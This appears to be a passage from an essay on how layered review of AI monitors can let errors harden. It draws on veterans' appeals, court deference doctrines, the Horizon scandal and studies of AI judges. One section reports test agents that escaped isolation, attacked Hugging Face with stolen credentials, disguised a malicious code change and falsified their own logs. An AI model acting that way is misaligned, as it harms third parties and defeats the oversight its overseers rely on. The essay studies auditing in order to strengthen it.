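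The Board's officials replied that the duty to explain was so loosely defined that the court could send back almost anything, and that the parties often agree to return a case without a judge examining it. Outright reversals are also rare. But court officials told the GAO that an agreement to return a case generally means the government has admitted an error or needs more information. A decision whose reasoning nobody can follow is also a poor basis for the next layer's review, even if its result is right.

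When the team respected judges' discretion, it confused the two grounds for deference that Horwitz separates. A judge's authority is a good reason not to change a decision, but it isn't a reason to record that decision as accurate.

The definition of an error affected the Board's reported accuracy more than the size of the sample did. In 2001 the Board reported 87 percent accuracy, which the GAO thought was too low. The GAO calculated that the figure would have been 92 percent if the Board had left out defects such as formatting mistakes. The Board then stopped counting errors that could not lead the court to reverse a decision or send it back, as GAO staff confirmed in a later review. This should have made the accuracy rate a good forecast of the court's decisions, but the team greatly overestimated what the court would accept. By 2022 the Board was checking enough cases for a yearly margin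 of error of about 1.5 points, while changing the definition of an error would have moved the 2001 figure by five.

Ho and colleagues think the programme probably failed because of its design. Every error the team recorded lowered the accuracy rate the Board wanted to report, so the team could not easily both correct mistakes and keep that rate high. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. David Ames had been in charge of the quality reviews.

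Nobody audited the accuracy rate either. Curda found that one official calculated it without any check, and that the Board could no longer produce the original error data for two of the four years the GAO examined. Judges could ignore the team's corrections, and the Board did not track whether they did.

A company auditing its own monitor and reviewers can easily repeat these mistakes. It should keep the people who count errors separate from the managers whose results depend on the count, and follow each finding until someone corrects the error or explains why it was not one. It can also copy the researchers' test by auditing randomly chosen cases and checking later whether they turned out better than the others.

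### Auditors who had to rely on machines

The Board's attorneys could at least read the decisions they checked. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. Two staff members from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

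For its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR had access to about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and more than 70,000 messages and files. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to read a single transcript of a million words. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. This was also too much for the investigators to check, and they admit that they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent".

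Much of this was what Dotan calls avoidance deference, since the investigators had not read enough to form a view of their own. Deferring less would have meant a much smaller inquiry. They point out that nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available, though they expect that human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes.

The investigators caught some of the analysis agents' mistakes. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain.

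A subtler problem was that the analysis agents often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated, because the other agents had approved the proposal. A company that used the second agent to check the first would have become more confident in a misleading account. Yang measured shared errors of this kind among AI judges, and in an audit there may be no further layer to correct them.

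The model doing the analysis had also taken part in the incident. About 5 percent of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and all or nearly all of the rest ran on an unreleased research model. METR found no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but the investigators weren't confident they would have noticed a lie. An auditor should avoid using a model to review its own conduct when another capable model is available, though using a model from a different company did not reliably reduce shared errors in Yang's tests.

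Most transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, and about 7 percent contained entries the agents had falsified. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Their automated search had also missed some falsified entries they already knew about. An auditor who defers to a log is trusting whoever could change it, so agents must not be able to alter the records of their own actions.

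Some of the findings depend less on the analysis agents than others do. To estimate how much of the message traffic their transcripts covered, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that had sent it. They also checked their reconstructed times against 20 exact ones that OpenAI supplied. Readers can trust these results more than a story that an analysis agent chose and summarised, and the investigators helpfully explain which is which. An auditor with a thousand pages of machine analysis could make this distinction systematically by labelling each finding as checked in full, checked by sample or unchecked.

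Who chooses the evidence also matters. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted this limitation in their draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and much broader search. OpenAI also set the dates and agreed on seven questions with them. The questions did not cover whether the company's safeguards had worked, so the investigation can't serve as an audit of those safeguards.

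### Who may publish, redact or delay

The terms of that investigation let OpenAI remove any non-public information from the report except the investigation's broad scope and terms. The private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR states that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions. METR had made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

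Anthropic made a more permanent arrangement in October 2026. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Six people from METR received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require the removal of certain sensitive findings. It cannot veto publication, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

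A company could also ask for the right to delay publication. A delay can matter as much as a redaction when companies replace their models every few months. METR's verdict on the models that Anthropic had in mid-July appeared on November 5, nearly four months later, though nothing suggests that Anthropic delayed it.

The first large test of Anthropic's terms came that day. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

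METR audited Anthropic, because it saw the evidence and reached its own view. Readers of the report can't check most of the reasons, so they have to defer to METR rather than to Anthropic. That holds only while the auditor can publish its conclusion, disclose that something is missing and say whether the omission mattered. If a company could prevent any of these disclosures, readers would be deferring to the company without knowing it.

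There is some evidence that the arrangement lets auditors disagree publicly with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

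Even so, redaction can make the visible evidence misleading. Suppose an auditor has ten equally strong pieces of evidence, six pointing to danger and four to safety, and each one doubles or halves the odds of danger. Together they multiply the odds by 4. If the company removes four of the six worrying pieces, the rest divide the odds by 4. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, in a study of how fast AI is accelerating research, the details most useful to a competitor are probably the ones that bear most on the risk. Readers of a heavily redacted report should therefore give more weight to the auditor's stated conclusion than to the unredacted evidence.

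The drawback is that outside experts can't test the auditor's reasoning. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion is most useful. Anthropic could give a second evaluator the same access and have it write down its conclusions before reading METR's.

Auditors may also soften a report even when nothing is redacted. METR acknowledges that, during the OpenAI investigation, it knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some judgment calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor who needs the company's permission for the next audit has a justification burden of its own, because criticism puts that permission at greater risk than reassurance does.

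SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced its terms. Those terms include a right to publish, which answers part of the objection but not the point about revocation. METR can tell the public that a threshold may have been crossed, but it cannot make Anthropic stop.

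Auditors also face financial pressure. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard when the auditor needs the company's offices, data and computers to do the work.

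An industry could weaken these ties by paying auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and assigning them to companies at random, so that auditors would not lose work by being strict. A second auditor could recheck a random sample of each auditor's findings. Random assignment needs enough auditors, though, and METR has already examined both Anthropic and OpenAI. The same measures are easier inside a single company, where the team that runs the monitor should not choose its auditors, set their budget or decide which sessions they see.

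### Planted errors and warning signs

An auditor can test the whole chain by planting errors at the start and following them through. Suppose an auditor plants 60 dangerous commands, arranged so that none can really run, as in Anthropic's tester study. The monitor flags 54, and reviewers keep 45 of those blocked. The two teams may find their separate rates acceptable, since the monitor caught 90 percent and the reviewers upheld 83 percent of what reached them. Yet a quarter of the dangerous commands got through, six missed by the monitor and nine released by the reviewers. With a sample of only 60, the chain's true miss rate could be nearly 5 percent even if it had stopped every command.

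The auditor should also plant harmless commands that have been wrongly blocked, to see whether reviewers lift the block. Reviewers must not be able to tell planted cases from real ones, and the auditor must remove the planted cases from the company's statistics afterwards.

Auditors need the same test. The company can slip decided cases into an auditor's sample, some with known mistakes and some it knows to be right. It then learns how often the auditor catches mistakes and how often the auditor wrongly flags correct decisions, and it needs both rates to correct the reported accuracy. The Board of Veterans' Appeals could have used this test to learn how lenient its team was, without waiting for the court.

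Between tests, auditors can find warning signs in the ordinary records. The simplest check is to compare the number of overrides with the monitor's known error rate. If about 100 of a monitor's 1,000 verdicts are wrong and reviewers override only five, at least about 95 errors went uncorrected. Most warning signs could have an innocent explanation, so an auditor should treat them as reasons to look more closely.

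| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers override almost nothing, although the monitor has a known error rate | The company told them to uphold flags on irreversible actions | Compare actions that can and can't be undone |
| Reviewers release blocked commands within seconds | The cases are simple | Time them on planted cases that require opening a file |
| Accuracy stays level while the workload jumps | The company added staff or the new cases are easier | Redecide a sample from before and after |
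| Auditors find far fewer errors than outsiders find in the same cases | The outsiders use a broader definition | Have both apply both definitions to a shared sample |
| Reviewers reject most of the auditors' corrections | The auditors are often wrong | Give the disputed cases to someone who doesn't know who decided what |

The Board of Veterans' Appeals would have set off the third warning. It decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, 62 percent more, and still reported 94 percent accuracy. Each judge had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, and a typical case file ran to thousands of pages. One judge described signing decisions under this pressure that they would never have signed in earlier years.

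## Keep errors from hardening across layers and records

Suppose the monitor blocks the deletion of an abandoned personal branch because it mistakes the branch for a shared one. The programmer suspects the block is wrong but isn't sure, and leaves it in place. An auditor later finds that the programmer acted reasonably. The log now shows three layers in agreement, although only the monitor judged whether the branch was shared. If an engineer then adds the case to the monitor's training examples as a correct block, the next version will be more likely to make the same mistake.

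The error was treated as settled because each layer deferred to the one before it (stacked deference), and because the engineer then used the result without knowing that anyone had deferred.

### Three approvals, one judgment

Suppose a monitor gives 1,000 verdicts and gets 100 wrong. Two later layers review every verdict, never overturn a correct one, and each correct 25 percent of the errors that reach them. The first leaves 75 errors and the second leaves about 56, or 5.6 percent of all verdicts. If each layer corrected 70 percent of the errors instead, the first would leave 30 and the second would leave 9, or 0.9 percent of all verdicts.

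In both chains, all three layers appear to agree on every surviving verdict, but their agreement is much stronger evidence in one chain than in the other. The odds that a monitor verdict is right start at 9 to 1. Approval by a reviewer who lets 75 percent of the errors through multiplies those odds by only 1.33 (100 divided by 75), while approval by one who lets 30 percent through multiplies them by 3.33.

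| Share of errors the two later layers correct | Errors left in 1,000 verdicts | Odds that a verdict all three layers approved is right |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 25% | About 56 | 16 to 1 |
| 25% and 70% | About 23 | 40 to 1 |
| 70% and 70% | 9 | 100 to 1 |

A manager who mistook the three layers for independent judges, each right 90 percent of the time, would put the odds that they are right when all three agree at 729 to 1.

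Adding more layers that defer to earlier ones is a slow way to fix this. Four layers that each correct 25 percent leave about 32 errors, slightly more than a single layer that corrects 70 percent would leave. The correction rate will probably also fall along the chain, because errors that survive one review tend to be harder to catch and a reviewer who sees two earlier approvals has more reason to defer. If the last layer in the first chain corrected only 10 percent, about 68 errors would remain.

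### Deference on top of deference in the courts

A California jury convicted Joshua Richter of murder, and he later argued that his lawyer had done too little to challenge the prosecution's blood evidence. Courts defer to lawyers on such choices because almost any failed defence looks poor in hindsight. Richter lost in the state courts and asked the federal courts for habeas corpus, an order that frees someone from unlawful custody. Federal judges can generally grant it only if the state court's decision was unreasonable, not merely wrong.

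In *Harrington v. Richter* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed an appeals court that had sided with Richter. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Habeas Review* (2011) excerpts the passage that calls federal review of state rulings on a lawyer's performance "doubly" deferential. Federal judges ask only whether there is "any reasonable argument that counsel satisfied Strickland's deferential standard", which is the test for lawyers set in an earlier case, *Strickland*. In effect, a federal judge asks whether a state judge could reasonably have thought that a lawyer could reasonably have chosen that defence, so no judge has to decide whether it was a good choice.

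California's highest court had rejected Richter's claim without giving reasons. According to SCOTUSblog, the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal judges still had to defer to that decision because the statute requires a decision but not an explanation. A reviewer who followed this rule would uphold a monitor's unexplained "block" whenever they could think of a good reason for it, even if the monitor hadn't relied on that reason.

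The Supreme Court's reluctance to revisit facts on which two lower courts agree can add another layer of deference. If the appeals court applied clear-error review, it decided only that the trial judge's findings weren't clearly wrong. Treating the two courts' agreement as two independent findings therefore counts one judge's view of the evidence twice.

Asylum cases go from an immigration judge to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then to a federal appeals court. Douglas Urias-Orellana fled El Salvador with his wife and child in 2021. He said a hit man who had shot two of his half-brothers was after the family, and that the man's associates had repeatedly demanded money and once assaulted him. The immigration judge ruled that this did not amount to persecution, partly because the family had escaped danger by moving within the country. The Board agreed.

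In March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the government in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*. An appeals court may now reverse the Board on this question only if "any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to conclude to the contrary" (Dallas, *Court unanimously sides with government in immigration dispute*). Before the ruling, six federal appeals courts had decided the question afresh and five had deferred to the Board (Valdez, 2026, *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens’ Access*).

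The number of deferential reviews in this chain depends on the question. Under the regulations that applied to the case, the Board accepted an immigration judge's findings of fact unless they were clearly wrong, but decided for itself whether the facts amounted to persecution. A mistake about what had happened in El Salvador therefore went through two deferential reviews, while a mistake about whether it amounted to persecution went through one fresh review and then a deferential one.

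In the veterans' system, a regional office decides a disability benefits claim, and the Board of Veterans' Appeals then decides it again from scratch. The Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims reviews the Board's factual findings only for clear error, and the next court up can't review most of those findings.

Joshua Bufkin claimed serving in the Air Force had given him post-traumatic stress disorder. One doctor diagnosed it, two found he didn't have it, and a fourth diagnosed it but said other doctors might disagree. By law, the veteran gets the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is roughly balanced. The Board of Veterans' Appeals found that it wasn't, and Bufkin wanted the veterans' court to weigh the evidence afresh. In *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), seven U.S. Supreme Court justices held that whether the evidence is balanced is mainly a factual question, which the veterans' court reviews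 only for clear error.

*Bufkin* leaves two rules in conflict. The benefit-of-the-doubt rule resolves close cases in the veteran's favor, but under clear-error review the veterans' court defers to the Board on close questions, including whether the evidence was close in the first place. Justice Jackson, dissenting with Justice Gorsuch, argued that Congress amended the law in 2002 because it worried that the court was "rubberstamping" the Board's decisions. The majority answered that Congress would have named a new standard if it had wanted one.

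A company can weaken its own precautions in the same way. Suppose it instructs the monitor to block any command when the user's consent is in doubt, and the monitor mistakes a doubtful request for clear permission. A reviewer who may correct only clear errors will let many of these mistakes stand. The company should have reviewers decide for themselves whether consent was doubtful enough for the rule to apply.

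### Finality, cost and respect

Courts accept stacked deference partly to save resources, a reason that a company might share. *Harrington* tells judges to be "vigilant and independent" in habeas cases, but adds that this takes substantial resources, which judges misspend if they ignore the limits on their review. *Courts Must Defer to Immigration Judges on Asylum, Justices Say* (Wise, 2026) reports that in *Urias-Orellana*, the Justice Department argued that limited review makes asylum decisions more efficient, while the family's lawyers replied that the courts were abdicating their role. Deference in one case can also spread to others. The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) argues that the *Urias-Orellana* ruling foreshadowed three decisions later that term that gave the executive branch extraordinary deference over immigration enforcement.

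Reviewers' limited time is a better argument for having fewer layers than for having several deferential ones. Suppose a clear-error review takes five minutes, a fresh review takes ten, and 100 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong. Two clear-error layers would take about 167 hours and leave 56 errors. A single fresh layer would take the same time and leave 30. But fresh reviewers also overturn some right verdicts, as most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied probably did. If they wrongly overturned more than about 2.9 percent of the 900 right verdicts, the single fresh layer would leave more errors than the two deferential ones.

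Finality matters to people who have to plan around a decision. A programmer who has permission to delete a branch shouldn't have to wonder whether the security team will withdraw that permission next week. Nobody needs a training label or an accuracy figure to be final, so a company can correct those whenever it finds a mistake.

Federal judges also defer because states have the right to run their own criminal courts, and because Congress put the immigration and veterans' boards in charge of certain decisions. The only reason to defer to a monitor is its knowledge, and others having deferred to it doesn't add to that knowledge.

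The wording of a standard may not show how many errors get past it. *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz, 2026) uses about 500,000 published opinions to compare how often government agencies won in court during periods since 1875 in which courts treated them differently. This Stiglitz is a scholar at Cornell, not the economist who wrote with Sah. Agencies did not consistently win more often when the law was more deferential. Litigants may bring different cases when the standard changes, which could hide a real effect. Even so, a company should measure its layers' correction rates with planted errors rather than infer them from the written policy.

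### From "not clearly wrong" to "correct"

*Deference Mistakes*, a 2015 paper by the law professors Masur and Ouellette, described how the meaning of a deferential ruling can change when a later court cites it. A court makes a deference mistake when it relies on an earlier decision without fully accounting for the standard that applied there.

In one habeas case, a federal appeals court declined to speculate about whether a defendant's rights could override Missouri's doctor-patient privilege. Because habeas review is restrictive, the court did not have to decide that question and found only that such a right was not clearly established. A later trial court nonetheless cited the case as holding that denying a defendant access to a witness's medical records did not violate the Constitution.

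In another example, from patent law, courts presume that a granted patent is valid and require clear and convincing evidence to strike it down. A new application gets no such presumption, yet the patent office sided with an applicant in a close case, citing a ruling in which a challenger had failed to meet the higher standard.

Masur and Ouellette argue that deference mistakes can push the law in one direction when one side appeals more often. Random mistakes would largely cancel out. In criminal cases, defendants bring nearly all appeals, and they usually complain that the trial judge admitted evidence against them. Appeals courts therefore publish many rulings that a judge was entitled to admit evidence and few that a judge was entitled to exclude it. A later judge who takes these rulings to mean that admitting the evidence was correct, rather than merely permitted, will admit more evidence.

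As a rough check, Masur and Ouellette searched federal appeals decisions for "plain error", a very deferential standard that applies when nobody objected at trial. They got about 3,000 results for admitted evidence and 500 for excluded evidence. They don't claim to have proved that deference mistakes have shifted the law, because many other things shift it too.

One-way review of a monitor's flags produces a similar imbalance. In the invented month, reviewers applying clear-error review upheld 120 blocks on harmless commands and about 17 on dangerous ones. They may have been right to uphold them, because a missed dangerous command can do so much harm. But if an engineer labels every upheld block "dangerous" and trains the next monitor on those labels, about 87 percent of the labels will be wrong. Even after fresh review, 20 of about 34 labels would be wrong. The next monitor would probably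 flag more harmless commands, and reviewers who upheld most of those flags would supply more bad labels.

Reviewers who search old cases for guidance can make the same mistake. They may read ten blocks upheld under clear-error review as ten rulings that the policy forbids deleting personal branches, although nobody has decided what the policy means.

### Accuracy that rises as scrutiny falls

Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, and that reviewers overturn 25 of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. A company that counts only overturned verdicts as errors will report 97.5 percent accuracy, but the true figure is 90 percent. Auditors who count only clear errors overstate accuracy in the same way.

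The company may then use the inflated figure to justify more deference. The odds that a verdict is right appear to be 39 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, so a reviewer who believes the figure will require more than four times as much evidence before overturning a verdict. If reviewers therefore overturn only 10 of the next 100 errors, reported accuracy will rise to 99 percent, and it will reach 100 percent if they stop reviewing altogether, even though the monitor has not improved.

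### AI reviewers and a wrong status line

AI reviewers may be especially prone to accept claims in a record. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) asked four AI judges to check answers that cited technical standards for the internet. Some answers cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the title, date and summary of both standards, and could often work out from these that the older one was obsolete.

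In some runs, the judges also saw a line from a record of which standards were still in force. Shah and colleagues had deleted half the replacements from that record, so for 24 obsolete standards the line wrongly read "in force". They also tried presenting the line as an unverified note, or adding a warning that the record was incomplete.

| AI judge | Faults caught out of 24, from the documents alone | With the wrong line | With the line as an unverified note | With a warning |
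|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

In 75 of the 77 cases where the wrong line made a judge miss a fault, the judge passed the answer without comment, so a later reviewer would have seen no trace of a conflict. When Shah and colleagues let the judges report that the record and the documents disagreed, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, but the other three rarely or never did. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't clearly help any of them. A log entry such as "no error found" could mislead an AI auditor in the same way, even if it is accurate.

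The sample is small, and the choice of a dozen items can make a judge look much more resistant than it is. In an earlier pilot with 12 such faults, Claude caught 11 without the record and 10 with it, while Gemini fell from 12 to 0. The main test removed a different set of replacements, and Claude lost 8 of its 17 catches. Still, all four judges lost catches again when Shah and colleagues removed a second random set, but half of that set overlapped with the first. The test covers only one kind of document, and newer models may behave differently.

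The judges had reason to rely on the record. When it was correct, they caught nearly every obsolete citation and raised fewer false alarms about standards that newer documents had updated but not replaced. When Shah and colleagues warned them about gaps in the record, three of the judges recovered most of their catches, but their false alarms also returned to roughly the earlier level. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, rather than weighing the two against each other.

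Shah and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kapetanovic and others in which AI judges moved towards earlier scores they had seen, even after being told to disregard them. A status line may have a similar effect, though it is not quite the same as an earlier reviewer's verdict.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in local post offices, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself. The evidence came from Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office treated it as missing money.

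English law made the figures hard to challenge. Prosecutors who relied on a computer record once had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which considered it impractical. Courts then presumed a computer was working properly unless somebody produced evidence that it wasn't. Few defendants could, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records.

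Earlier convictions also helped protect Horizon from later challenges. Seema Misra tried to show that the system was at fault, but a jury convicted her in 2010. A Post Office lawyer then wrote that he hoped the case would discourage other defendants from attacking Horizon. Some defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft, and those pleas also made the system look reliable.

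In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, but by January 2024 the courts had overturned only about 100 in all. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024. The presumption about computers was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how courts should treat software-generated material and whether to change the rule.

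A company that treats its monitor as right until a programmer proves otherwise has adopted a similar presumption. This is reasonable if the company has recently measured the monitor's error rate and lets programmers see the logs they need to contest a verdict. The company should also consider complaints together. The Horizon helpline told many people who reported problems that nobody else was having any. If each complaint is only 1.5 times as likely when the monitor is faulty as when it is working properly, one complaint is weak evidence, but ten independent complaints multiply the odds of a fault by about 58.

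### Four remedies

The easiest remedy is to store the standard of review with each verdict. Masur and Ouellette suggest that judges note it in parentheses whenever they cite a case. A company's log could show whether a reviewer decided the case afresh, looked only for clear error or never saw it. An engineer could then use software to keep only the fresh decisions in the training data, which is safer than relying on each reader to notice the label. The log should also record the reviewer's estimate of danger separately from the decision to block.

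Masur and Ouellette also considered having judges state how they would have ruled without deference, but doubt that this would help, because a judge who has just upheld a decision may not want to admit that the case was close. A reviewer might be equally reluctant, so a company that wants a fresh opinion should ask a different person.

**Having one layer decide afresh.** If one of the two deferential layers decides afresh instead, errors in the first example fall from about 56 to 23. The total is the same whichever layer changes, but the harm may differ. An irreversible deletion needs the fresh decision before the command runs, while a training label or a precedent needs it only before anyone reuses the verdict. A company that can't decide every case afresh should start with the verdicts it plans to reuse, since an error in one will affect many later cases.

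A reviewer who can see two earlier approvals may not take a fresh look, even if instructed to. Hiding the approvals is more dependable than telling the reviewer to ignore them, especially if the reviewer is an AI model that behaves like the ones Shah and colleagues tested. After recording an opinion, the reviewer can see the approvals and the standard that each layer applied.

**Reopening old cases.** None of these measures corrects verdicts people have already relied on, so when a company finds a fault in its monitor, it should identify every verdict the faulty version gave and run the repaired version on the same inputs. If the two versions disagree on 1 percent of a million verdicts, reviewing each disagreement for five minutes would take one person about 833 hours. The company could start with clearances that may have caused harm and verdicts it has used as labels or precedents. The repaired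 monitor may still share some of the old one's errors, so a person should also check a sample of the cases where the two agree.

If wrongly reversing a verdict would do little harm, the company can reverse a whole class of verdicts at once. Parliament did this for the Horizon convictions, accepting that it might clear some guilty people, because individual appeals were taking too long. A company could lift every block that rested on the faulty rule, provided that the actions this would allow are reversible. It also has to recalculate its accuracy figures and retrain any model that learned from the bad labels. To do any of this, it must have recorded which version of the monitor gave each verdict, what inputs the monitor received and where the company used the result.
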